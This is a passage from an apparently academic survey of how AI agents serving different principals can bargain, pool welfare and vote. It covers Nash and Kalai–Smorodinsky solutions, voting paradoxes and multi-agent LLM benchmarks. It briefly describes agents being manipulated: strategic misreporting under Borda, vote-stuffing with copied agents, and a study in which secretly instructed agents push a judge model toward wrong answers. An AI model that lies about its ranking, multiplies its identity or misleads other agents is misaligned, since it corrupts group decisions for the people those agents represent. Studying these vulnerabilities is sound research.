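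The product still depends on the baseline. If the cities would get the small plant C (1, 1) without an agreement, the group maximises (1 + 6*p*)(3 − 2*p*), and the probability of A falls from 5/6 to 2/3. City 2 then expects 2.67 instead of 2.33. Maximising the sum gives the same choice whatever the baseline, and the egalitarian solution stays at (3.5, 3.5) because both cities' fallbacks rose by the same amount.

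Groups that want to add utilities without a common unit often normalise them first, for example by giving each party's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. If failing to agree is the worst outcome for both agents, the utilities of A become (1, 0.5) and those of B become (0.25, 1). The totals are 1.5 and 1.25, so A is chosen, whatever units the agents originally used.

However, the scale now depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the list also includes an extravagant plant worth 40 to city 1 and nothing to city 2. City 1's rescaled payoffs from A and B shrink to 0.2 and 0.05, while city 2's stay the same. The totals are 0.7 for A, 1.05 for B and 1 for the extravagant plant. B now wins because of an option that the group rejects, so city 2's agent would have good reason to put that option on the list.

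Normalising also assumes that everybody has the same amount at stake. A person who slightly prefers one film to another gets the same range as a person who would be ill after seeing the wrong one. If each party takes part in many varied decisions, normalising over all of them together would let a party care more about some decisions than others, but it would still treat a party with few strong wishes like one with many.

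### What each rule gives up

John Nash proposed the product in 1950 and proved that it is the only bargaining solution that satisfies four axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: the solution lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set and baseline treat the parties alike, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: the solution doesn't depend on the units or zero points of the parties' utilities.
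- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options doesn't change the solution, as long as the solution itself and the baseline remain available.

The two sites illustrate his short proof. The product is largest at (7, 2.33). Dividing city 1's payoffs by 7 and city 2's by 2.33 turns this point into (1, 1), and the frontier *u*₁ + 3*u*₂ = 14 into a line on which the rescaled payoffs add up to 2. If the cities could reach the whole triangle under this line, with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), symmetry and efficiency would together require (1, 1), because the triangle is symmetric between them. The rescaled feasible set is part of this triangle and contains (1, 1), so by the independence axiom (1, 1) is its solution too. By scale invariance, the solution in the original payoffs is then (7, 2.33).

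In this proof, the solution is the midpoint of a line that stretches far beyond A and B, to points where one city gets nothing. The cities' actual best payoffs, 8 and 4, don't affect it. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky thought the parties' best payoffs should matter, and they replaced the independence axiom with monotonicity. Suppose the options improve so that one party's best possible payoff stays the same but, for every payoff that party might get, the other can get at least as much as before. Monotonicity requires that the other party not end up worse off.

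The Nash solution fails this test. Suppose A becomes better for city 2, giving (8, 2.3) instead of (8, 2). The product is then largest at A itself. City 2 gets 2.3, down from 2.33, although the only change was in its favor. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, city 2's payoff rises from 2.8 to about 2.9. The loss under the Nash solution is small here, but it gives city 2's agent a reason to hide an improvement or refuse to make it.

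The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the opposite weakness. Suppose the government forbids any lottery that gives B more than a 50% chance. The ban still allows the 40% chance of B that the cities had agreed on, but it lowers city 2's best possible payoff from 4 to 3. The solution therefore moves to a 24% chance of B, with payoffs of about (6.6, 2.5), so city 2 does worse even though the ban removed only lotteries the cities hadn't chosen.

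This is a flaw only if options the group rejects should not affect what a party can claim. Under the Shapley value with side payments, a party's favourite option counts in its favour even if the group rejects it, so someone who accepts that rule should have little trouble with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Someone who worries that agents will add or remove options strategically has more reason to prefer the Nash solution.

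| Rule | Pareto efficiency | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sum after normalising | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

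The table is for two parties and assumes that each rule breaks ties evenly. The sum violates monotonicity more severely than the Nash solution. If B improved from (2, 4) to (7, 4), the sum would switch to it, and city 1 would get 7 instead of 8 because one of its options had become better. Power means with finite *ρ*, other than the product, have the same pattern as the generalised Gini function.

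The axioms don't matter equally in every group, so counting the entries can underrate the sum. If the agents measure payoffs in dollars and the principals are about equally rich, their payoffs are already comparable. Scale invariance is then unnecessary, and it excludes useful information about how much each principal has at stake. A rule that satisfies it doesn't distinguish between city 2 losing its water supply and losing its view.

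### Welfare functions as training objectives

Reinforcement learning usually works with a single reward, so developers who want an agent to serve several parties can train it on a welfare function of the parties' payoffs. They must then choose whether to apply the function before or after averaging over chance. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide which of two users gets a resource, so the payoffs are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the welfare function is the product of the payoffs. Averaging first gives each user an expected payoff of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. Applying the function first gives 0, because one user gets nothing however the coin lands. If the welfare function is the sum of the payoffs, both methods give 1.

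Siddique and colleagues argue that only the first calculation, the welfare of expected returns (where a return is the total reward over an episode), properly guarantees fair treatment. Diamond's objection rests on the same view. But if the agent could split the resource and give each user 0.5 for certain, the split would score no higher than the coin toss on this measure. It would score higher on expected welfare, and most people who have to live with a single result would prefer it. When the agent makes many independent tosses, each user's total will probably be close to its expected value, so the choice between the two measures matters much less.

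With either calculation, the developer can't apply the welfare function at each step and add up the results. Suppose that at each of two steps the agent can give 1 to either user. The product of the users' rewards at each step is 0 for both actions, so a reward based on it doesn't help the agent choose between them. Over the whole episode, the product is 1 if each user gets one unit and 0 if the same user gets both. The right action at the second step also depends on who received the first unit, which an agent that sees only the current situation can't know. Siddique and colleagues therefore give the agent a running total of each party's rewards.

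Their method starts from a policy trained to maximise the total reward and leaves that policy unchanged. A second network, trained offline, estimates how each action would affect the welfare function given the running totals of reward, and the system uses these estimates to adjust the probabilities of the original policy's actions. An operator could therefore switch to a new criterion, for example after a change in regulation, without retraining the original policy. The method works only if the system can observe each party's reward separately during use.

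A fair agent may also need to randomise. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows that random policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, and that policies which take past rewards into account can be fairer than those which don't. The two sites illustrate both points. With a Gini weight of 0.8 on the worse-off city, the best single site is A, which scores 3.2, but a lottery that picks A with probability 1/4 and B otherwise scores 3.5. If the cities had to build four plants, they could get the same average without a lottery by building one at A and three at B, which would give each city 14, or 3.5 per plant.

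### A geometric-mean reward for a chatbot

Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on maths problems, writing, ambiguous questions and potentially harmful requests. They gave each answer one score for the user and one for the model. Both scores reward good answers and suitable length. The user's score also penalises long reasoning, and the model's also rewards following a prescribed format and setting out a sensible payoff table.

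One justification for using the geometric mean of the two scores is that a welfare function should be symmetric, rise with each score, and be zero if either score is zero. The last condition rules out the average and every other power mean with exponent *ρ* above zero. The harmonic mean also meets all three conditions, so they don't uniquely determine the geometric mean.

The experiment compared models trained on the user's score alone, the model's score alone, the average and the geometric mean. The results for the last two were:

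| Task | User's score: average / geometric mean | Model's score: average / geometric mean | Joint welfare: average / geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.292 / 0.417 | 0.626 / 0.611 | 0.426 / 0.500 |
| Writing | 0.397 / 0.465 | 0.780 / 0.753 | 0.554 / 0.590 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 / 0.656 | 0.798 / 0.816 | 0.701 / 0.731 |
| Possibly harmful requests | 0.620 / 0.622 | 0.804 / 0.824 | 0.682 / 0.714 |

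Joint welfare is the geometric mean, so a model trained on it had an advantage on that measure. The user's score is more informative because it was usually the lower of the two. It rose on all four tasks, as one would expect from a criterion that favours the worse-off party.

But the model trained on the geometric mean also did better on the average of the two scores. On maths, for example, its average was 0.514, compared with 0.459 for the model trained to maximise the average. This couldn't have happened if both training runs had found the best policy for their reward, so part of the improvement must come from how well the training worked. The experiment can't separate that from the merits of the criterion. The result is also harder to interpret because the model was instructed to choose the action with the largest sum of payoffs, although its reward was the geometric mean.

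Zhu and colleagues also asked three people to rate answers to 80 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.15 for the model trained on the geometric mean, 3.73 for a model that had only learned from example answers, and 3.46 for the original model. The raters didn't see answers from the model trained on the average, so their ratings support the training method as a whole but don't show which welfare function people prefer.

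### Fairness through mediators

A welfare function can also guide a third party that has only limited control over the agents. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games in which one agent leads at each step and the others respond. The agents care only about their own rewards, but a mediator chooses who leads and learns to maximise the smallest expected return among the agents.

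In their prisoner's dilemma, a leader that cooperates gets 2 and the follower 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and the follower −2. In their version of Chicken, a leader that goes straight gets 7 and the follower 2, a leader that swerves gets 2 and the follower 7, and if the leader brakes, both get 6. Each episode has four steps, so in two-player Chicken, a selfish leader that stays in charge leaves the other agent with a total of 8, while two selfish leaders that alternate get 18 each. If the leader always brakes, both get 24.

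The mediator encourages leaders to brake by keeping track of past rewards. Leading is profitable, and an agent that has taken more than its share is less likely to lead again. This incentive disappears at the last step because there are no later turns. In a simplified test with 50,000 training episodes, an agent learned to brake at the first three steps and go straight at the fourth. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator threaten to transfer rewards between the agents at the end of the episode, and the agent then learned to brake at all four steps.

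In the main experiments, groups of two and four agents trained for 200,000 episodes, and each experiment was repeated five times. The experiments compared the full mediator with a fixed leader, alternating leaders, leaders chosen by vote, and mediators without some of the incentives. The full mediator produced the highest minimum return in every matrix game. Its minimum return was the best possible in Chicken and close to the best possible in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents must cooperate and share the lead. Results with voting varied widely because the voters were selfish and often failed to agree.

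Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also tested agents that gather resources on a grid. A leader could choose a resource worth 5 to itself and 1 to the other agent, or one worth 4 to each. When every agent had a selfish option, only the full mediator consistently led them to choose the equal option.

These games favoured the egalitarian rule because the fair action also had the largest total payoff. Braking yields a total of 12 instead of 9, cooperating 3 instead of 1, and the equal resource 8 instead of 6. The experiments show that a mediator can make selfish leaders behave well, at least when followers respond in simple ways and the mediator can threaten a transfer. They don't show how much total payoff the agents would lose in a case like the two-site example, where the egalitarian rule lowers the total from 10 to 7.

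## Voting among agents

In a vote, each agent reports a ranking of some or all of the options, and a rule selects the winner. Voting usually doesn't require numbers for what each agent would gain, as welfare functions do, or money, as compensation does. It therefore suits groups whose members can't pay each other or measure how strongly they prefer one option to another.

Voting doesn't help two agents that disagree. In the two-site example, city 1 ranks A above B above C, and city 2 ranks B above A above C. Any rule that treats the cities alike and the sites alike leaves A and B tied. With three or more agents, a majority can form.

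### One set of rankings, five outcomes

Suppose nine colleagues want to meet in person, and their AI assistants have to choose the city. If the assistants can't agree, the colleagues will hold a video call instead.

| Number of assistants | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lisbon | Prague | Vienna | Oslo |
| 3 | Oslo | Prague | Vienna | Lisbon |
| 2 | Vienna | Oslo | Prague | Lisbon |

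Five common rules lead to five different outcomes:

- Plurality counts only first places. Lisbon wins with 4.
- A ranked runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot. Prague goes out first, then Vienna, whose two votes pass to Oslo. Oslo beats Lisbon by 5 to 4.
- The Borda count gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last. Prague wins with 16 points, ahead of Oslo and Vienna with 13 each and Lisbon with 12.
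- Approval voting lets each agent approve as many options as it likes. If the four Lisbon supporters approve only Lisbon, the three Oslo supporters approve everything except Lisbon, and the other two approve only Vienna, then Vienna wins with 5 approvals.
- Consensus requires an option that every agent accepts. If the agents accept only what they approved, no city passes and the colleagues hold the video call.

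Pareto efficiency can't decide between the four cities, because all of them are efficient. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so it selects Lisbon even though five of the nine assistants rank it last. The result of approval voting depends on which cities each assistant considers acceptable, which the rankings don't show.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Comparing the cities two at a time doesn't settle the dispute, because the results form a cycle. Oslo beats Prague by 5 to 4, Prague beats Vienna by 7 to 2, and Vienna beats Oslo by 6 to 3. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. The smallest example has three agents, who rank three options XYZ, YZX and ZXY. X then beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by 2 to 1.

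A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the agents first vote between Oslo and Prague, and then between the winner and Vienna, Vienna wins. Oslo wins if they start with Prague against Vienna, and Prague wins if they start with Vienna against Oslo. Lisbon can't win in any order because it loses to every other city.

Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the difficulty is general. With at least two agents and at least three options, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

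- It accepts every possible combination of rankings and always produces a complete and transitive ranking for the group.
- If every agent ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- No agent is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

Majority comparisons violate the first condition because they can produce cycles. The Borda count violates the third, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. (Nash's axiom of the same name is a different condition.) Suppose the hotels in Vienna fill up and every assistant moves Vienna to the bottom of its list. Oslo then gets 19 points and Prague 18, so Oslo wins, although no assistant has changed how it ranks Oslo against Prague.

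Some groups can avoid the problem because their preferences have a simple structure. If five agents are setting a thermostat and each prefers temperatures closer to its own ideal, the middle ideal beats every other temperature in a majority vote. Groups can also add up payoffs on a common scale, which contain more information than rankings. This meets the other conditions, but it requires comparing payoffs between agents, which voting was supposed to avoid.

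### Can a voting rule resist manipulation?

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that strategic voting is hard to avoid. Among rules that select a single winner without using chance, accept every ranking and allow at least three options to win, only dictatorships are strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. A simple majority vote between two options is also strategyproof, because voting for the option one likes less can only help that option.

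Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025), in *Lark*, describe a planning system that conflicts with this theorem if one takes their description literally. A language model proposes strategies, the system simulates how stakeholders would rank them, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. With *k* strategies, the score of strategy *x* is

*B*(*x*) = Σ *w*ⱼ × (*k* − rankⱼ(*x*)),

where *w*ⱼ is the influence of stakeholder *j* and rankⱼ(*x*) is the strategy's place in that stakeholder's ranking. They call this mechanism "robust to strategic manipulation".

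The two-site example shows that a city can gain by misreporting its ranking. Suppose city 1 has an influence of 0.4 and city 2 has 0.6. With honest rankings, A scores 1.4, B scores 1.6 and C scores 0, so B wins. If city 1 falsely ranks B last, below C, the small plant that neither city wants, B's score drops to 1.2 and C's rises to 0.4. A then wins, and city 1 gets 8 instead of 2.

City 2 can respond by ranking A last. If the cities have equal influence and both use this trick, all three options score 1, and a tie-break could select C, the worst plant for both. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem unless one stakeholder has enough weight to be a dictator.

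The experiments with the system don't support the claim either. Tanugula and colleagues ran it on 30 invented scenarios and found that replacing the Borda count with simple averaging lowered the quality score by 2.4 points out of 50, but they didn't test what happens when a stakeholder lies. Jean-Charles de Borda, the French mathematician the rule is named after, reportedly said he intended it only for honest people.

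Manipulation requires some knowledge. City 1 has to expect that B will win and that C is too unpopular to win instead. This requirement may protect a large secret ballot, but it offers less protection when assistants have just discussed the options at length.

A group can also avoid the theorem by using chance. Under random dictatorship, it draws one ballot at random and adopts that agent's favourite. An agent that names anything else only makes its favourite less likely to win, so honesty is always best. For the two cities, this amounts to a coin toss between A and B. Armstrong and Mattei (2026) find in *Optimal Voting* that random rules of this type achieve much less welfare than the best rules that don't use chance.

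### When a majority outweighs a large loss

Suppose two agents would each gain 1 from a proposal and a third would lose 10. The proposal wins a majority vote by 2 to 1, but it fails the compensation test because the combined gain of 2 is too small to make up for the loss of 10. If two agents would instead lose 1 each and the third would gain 10, the proposal would lose the vote but pass the test.

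The ballots would be the same if the third agent lost 0.1 instead of 10, so no rule that uses only rankings can distinguish the two cases. If all gains and losses were the same size, majority rule and the test would always give the same result, except in ties. Consensus would protect the third agent, but it would also let an agent that loses 0.1 block a large gain for everyone else. If promises made before the vote are binding, the third agent could pay one of the others 3 to vote no, much less than the 10 it would otherwise lose.

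The compensation test favours principals who can afford to pay, whereas a vote gives rich and poor principals the same weight, so the test isn't always the better guide. Voting therefore seems most reasonable when the principals' stakes are roughly equal, or when money is a poor measure of them.

Armstrong and Mattei study how well rankings can serve a welfare function on average. They consider positional scoring rules, such as Borda, plurality and veto, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. Veto gives one point for every place except the last. Each agent's payoffs come independently from the same probability distribution, which favours no option in advance.

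To maximise the sum of payoffs, the points for each place should equal the average payoff that agents get from the option they rank there. With three options and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, these averages are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The steps are equal, so the best rule is Borda. For the Nash product, the points should equal the average logarithm of the payoff, which is about −0.33, −0.83 and −1.83. Rescaling the points so that first place gets 1 and last place gets 0 gives this comparison:

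| Welfare function | First place | Second place | Last place | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Borda |
| Nash | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | Between Borda and veto |
| Egalitarian | 1 | 1 | 0 | Veto |

The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the Nash rule penalises a last place more than Borda does. The egalitarian rule penalises only last places. The utilitarian result holds for any number of voters, while the Nash and egalitarian results in the table hold as the number of voters grows.

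These results assume honest rankings and independent voters. Because all payoffs come from one distribution, no agent systematically has more at stake than another. In simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, Armstrong and Mattei also placed voters and options at random points in space and had voters prefer nearby options. The best scores often had quite different shapes, although Borda came close to the best rule when the points filled a cube. No standard rule did well in every setting, so a group needs some idea of its members' preferences to choose the best rule.

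### Votes on questions of fact

The agents discussed so far want different things. Agents also vote on questions with a correct answer, such as which disease a patient has. If they all want the correct answer, the standard for a voting rule is how often it picks that answer.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains why voting can help. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with the same probability above one half, independently of the others. A majority of three or more is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With five voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

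10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If 101 agents vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, voting is less accurate than relying on a single agent, and with five voters the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Five copies of one model don't vote independently. If each copy has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly and they always give the same answer, the majority is also right 60% of the time. If they all give the same answer to half the questions and answer the rest independently, the majority is right 64% of the time. Adding more copies can't raise this above 80%, because they don't correct shared mistakes.

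Giving agents different prompts doesn't make their votes independent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, note that agents built on language models often share training data, biases from alignment training and cues in their prompts. Several agents may then repeat the same false reasoning, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

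In *When Agents Disagree*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make the same error in medical diagnosis. For each of five models, they set up five agents with different prompting strategies and asked them to diagnose synthetic patients from a list of 49 diseases. They then added a sixth agent that used the same model with a neutral prompt. When the five agents' most common answer and the sixth agent's answer were both wrong, the two answers matched in 59% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

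Independent doctors would also share some errors, since misleading symptoms may point to the same wrong disease. But Chen and colleagues also had each model estimate how likely the symptoms would be under each disease. When this estimate and the most common answer were both wrong, they named the same disease in only 20% to 41% of cases. This suggests that a different way of reasoning adds some independence, although these estimates were also less accurate, so their errors may just have been more scattered.

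### Voting, consensus and judges compared

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found that most systems use majority voting, consensus or a judge, which is another model that reads the answers and decides. Tillmann infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal procedure exists, but this treats the agents' answers as preferences. When a question has a right answer, the best procedure is the one that finds it most often, and Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out such a procedure. In a later survey, *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 20.6% of the systems continued until all agents agreed and 13.4% had a judge evaluate the arguments.

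Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven of these procedures while keeping everything else the same. Three agents, all running Llama 3 8B but playing different experts, discussed each question. Under consensus, they talked until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. Under voting, they talked for three rounds and then used simple, ranked, approval or cumulative voting, in which each agent divides up to 25 points among the answers. The average scores, in percent, were:

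| Task | One model reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (several reasoning steps) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

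The voting averages exclude approval voting, which produced no decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything. Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks and voting suits reasoning tasks, where voting led by 13.2 points on average. But two thirds of that lead comes from the murder mysteries, on which the 8B model failed to follow its instructions under consensus. The larger Llama 3 70B didn't have this problem, and the large lead disappeared. With the 70B model, discussion beat a single model reasoning step by step in only a few cases.

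The agents' independence seems to matter more than the voting rule. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 65.7% when the agents wrote their first answers separately and then saw only one another's solutions from the previous round. Adding agents also helped slightly, but adding rounds of discussion tended to lower accuracy.

Chen and colleagues likewise found small differences among seven voting rules. For four of their five models, the best and worst rules were less than two percentage points apart. The best rule was usually range voting, which adds up the probabilities that the agents assign to each disease. These probabilities are useful when the agents all want the right diagnosis, but an agent with an interest in the result could exaggerate its confidence.

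Judges haven't clearly done better than votes. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of judge, and the better one beat the best voting rule for only two of the five models. Kaesberg's master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), found that judges, like votes, did better on logic tasks than on knowledge tasks. Yang and colleagues compared majority voting with a judge in four multi-agent systems built on small Llama and Qwen models. On maths and general-knowledge tests, the judge's average score ranged from 1.1 points below majority voting to 0.1 points above it. Their own method, which compares the agents' reasoning at the points where it diverges, scored 2.7 to 3.6 points higher than majority voting.

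Judges may simply follow the majority. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent answered a question after reading the opinions of five others, some of which were secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models resisted one or two such agents, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. With all five arguing for a wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Longer arguments from a single misleading agent also lowered accuracy, so a judge may give extra weight to agents that write more.

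Most of these tasks have a correct answer, and the agents have no stake in which answer is chosen. The scores are therefore weak evidence about how to choose a holiday or a site for a power plant. Consensus may reduce factual errors because several agents check each statement, but when interests conflict, it lets any agent block a decision. The selfish learning agents of Dodwadmath and Maghsudi are closer to that situation, and they often failed to agree on a leader.

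A decision can involve both a question of fact, such as whether the ground at site A is stable, and a conflict of interest, such as whether city 2 should give up site B. If both cities' agents vote on whether the ground is stable, each has a reason to give the answer that favours its own site. The jury theorem's assumptions then fail even if the agents run on different models, so the cities would do better to ask experts who don't gain from either answer.

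### Who gets a vote when agents can be copied?

With one vote per agent, a principal can gain votes by registering more agents. Under plurality, Lisbon has four votes and Vienna has two. If a colleague who prefers Vienna registers three more assistants, Vienna wins by five votes to four.

Giving each principal one vote removes this advantage if the group can verify who the principals are. Verification is easiest when the principals are people. For companies, the group also has to decide whether a firm with ten subsidiaries counts as one principal or eleven.

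If votes are allotted by stake, as they are among shareholders, a principal with 100 shares has 100 votes whether it uses one agent or ten. But the number of votes can be a poor guide to power. If three principals have 49, 49 and 2 votes, any two of them form a majority, so the smallest has as much power as the others. If one has 51 of the 100 votes, it decides everything. Votes could instead depend on how much each principal stands to gain or lose, but then every principal would have a reason to exaggerate.

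Another approach is to find voting rules under which copies don't help. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) studies two requirements. False-name-proofness means that a voter never gains by casting extra copies of its own ballot. Participation means that a voter never does worse by voting than by abstaining.

Together, these requirements prevent a voting rule from counting how many agents hold each view. Suppose an agent adds a copy of its ballot. False-name-proofness means the new outcome can't be better for the agent, and participation means it can't be worse for the copy, which has the same preferences. Since the rankings have no ties, the outcome must stay the same. If 99 agents prefer X and one prefers Y, the outcome must therefore be the same as with one agent on each side, which excludes majority voting.

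Such a rule can't treat the options alike either. If one agent supports X and another supports Y, a rule that doesn't use chance has to favour one option in advance. If it favours X, Y can win only if everyone prefers Y. Consensus with a default works this way. It protects against copying because a single agent can already veto a proposal, and ten copies of it can do no more than that.

The problem becomes harder when agents choose a set of projects instead of a single option. If each agent's opinion of a project doesn't depend on which others go ahead, the group can decide each project separately, approving it either if anyone wants it or only if everyone does. But an agent may want either of two projects but not both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that when agents can have such preferences, no rule can meet both requirements while also treating projects alike, using only each agent's favourite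 set and allowing every set to win.

Using chance allows a group to treat all options alike, but it makes the result depend much less on the votes. In 2008, Vincent Conitzer identified every rule of this kind that remains safe even when the extra ballots differ from the voter's own. The most responsive of them draws two options at random. If all voters prefer the same one, it wins, and otherwise a fair coin decides. For the two cities and three plants, this gives A and B a 50% chance each and never selects C. The nine assistants don't agree on any pair, so each city has a 25% chance, the same as if nobody had voted.

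These results assume that new identities are free, as does most of the literature, according to Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023). Their paper, *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, studies what changes when each identity has a cost. If a principal would gain 6 from a different outcome and each extra identity costs 1, buying three votes is worthwhile but buying seven isn't. A fee can therefore protect votes with large margins better than close ones. It also excludes poor principals more readily than rich ones unless each principal's first vote is free, and making it free again requires knowing who the principals are.

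Copies of a model matter when agents vote on questions of fact, even if every principal is real and has one vote. If a thousand people use assistants that run on the same model, the assistants' votes on whether a bridge is safe may be little better as evidence than a single answer from the model. In a vote on where to hold a meeting, however, the group should count all thousand votes, because each assistant reports a different person's wishes.

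## How AI agents perform, and what happens when their criteria differ

Agents that bargain without a vote or formula to settle the matter can do badly by every criterion at once if they miss deals that all of them would prefer. Researchers measure this by giving agents known payoffs, letting them bargain and comparing the result with the best one available.

### Trading chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone and serve as money. Each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and 1 dollar a chip. The players take turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for another, and each makes three proposals. A player's payoff is the increase in the value of its chips.

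Two hundred sixteen people played the game in groups of three. Groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agents ran a program written for this game. The program tracks which values the other players might have, rules out those that conflict with their answers, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for its agent.

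Qian and colleagues measured each group's total gain as a percentage of the maximum that a planner who knew every participant's values could achieve without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80%, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o reached 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42% to 45%. Groups can't be expected to reach 100%, because of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about traders with private values.

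People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused.

The total gain does not show these differences. Suppose a seller values blue chips at 20 cents each, a buyer values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If the seller trades five blue chips for five green ones, the seller gains 1.50 dollars and the buyer gains 2 dollars. If the seller asks for only one green chip, the seller loses 50 cents and the buyer gains 4 dollars. The total is 3.50 dollars in both cases. The two prices for the folding bike in Anthropic's experiment likewise differed only in how they split the gain.

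A principal would therefore want to know how well an agent does against tougher bargainers. The chip game doesn't show this, because each group contained only one kind of agent. Both language models also date from 2024.

A real shopping assistant has to find a good seller before it can bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, uses invented customers and businesses to cover the whole process from search and enquiries to negotiation and payment. Researchers can use it to measure the welfare gains from such a market and how vulnerable its agents are to manipulation and bias. An assistant that bargains well but settles for the first seller it finds might do badly in this market, even if it does well in the chip game.

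### Binding deals among many parties

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds games from the position papers of a climate negotiation exercise in which participants represented different countries. A language model extracted what each party wanted to secure or avoid, but didn't play the games. In each turn, one party offers another a deal in which the two commit to certain actions, and neither can take a commitment back. Most goals require several commitments, and some count only when all of these are in place. The parties receive their payoffs at the end.

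The players are self-interested programs that know everyone's payoffs but can't calculate how such a large game will end. They differ in how they judge a deal while much is still undecided. Their score is the sum of all parties' payoffs minus what that sum would be without negotiation. The table gives average scores, with standard errors in brackets. In the random games, each party likes some goals and dislikes others, and the parties' interests often conflict.

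| How the players judge a deal | Five climate games | Large random games |
|---|---|---|
| By its immediate effect on their own payoff | 18.9 (7.6) | 7.6 (5.7) |
| Assuming that others will carry out credible threats | 26.6 (9.8) | −1.0 (8.0) |
| Assuming that the goals they like will be met anyway | −82.7 (51.4) | −9.5 (12.8) |
| By reinforcement learning (two methods) | – | about −45 (26) |

No method did best in every game. The players that expected threats did best in the climate games, where most goals were good for most parties. But in random games with mostly harmful goals and deals designed as traps, the same players lowered the total by 197.

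A negative score means that negotiating made the group worse off, although both parties to each deal expected to gain. The players may have misjudged what would happen later, or a deal between two parties may have harmed the rest. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes, and even a high score doesn't show that every party gained.

### Language models in two-player dilemmas

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes risks. In one, two rival defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Each story is structured as a game in which two players choose between two actions at the same time. The same model played both sides, without communication, and succeeded if the two choices produced the largest total payoff.

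| Game | What makes it difficult | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player gains by defecting | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way | 77% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but on different options | 47% |
| Stag hunt | The best joint action is risky if the other plays safe | 57% |
| Coordination | Both want to match and don't mind how | 80% |
| No conflict | Nothing | 100% |

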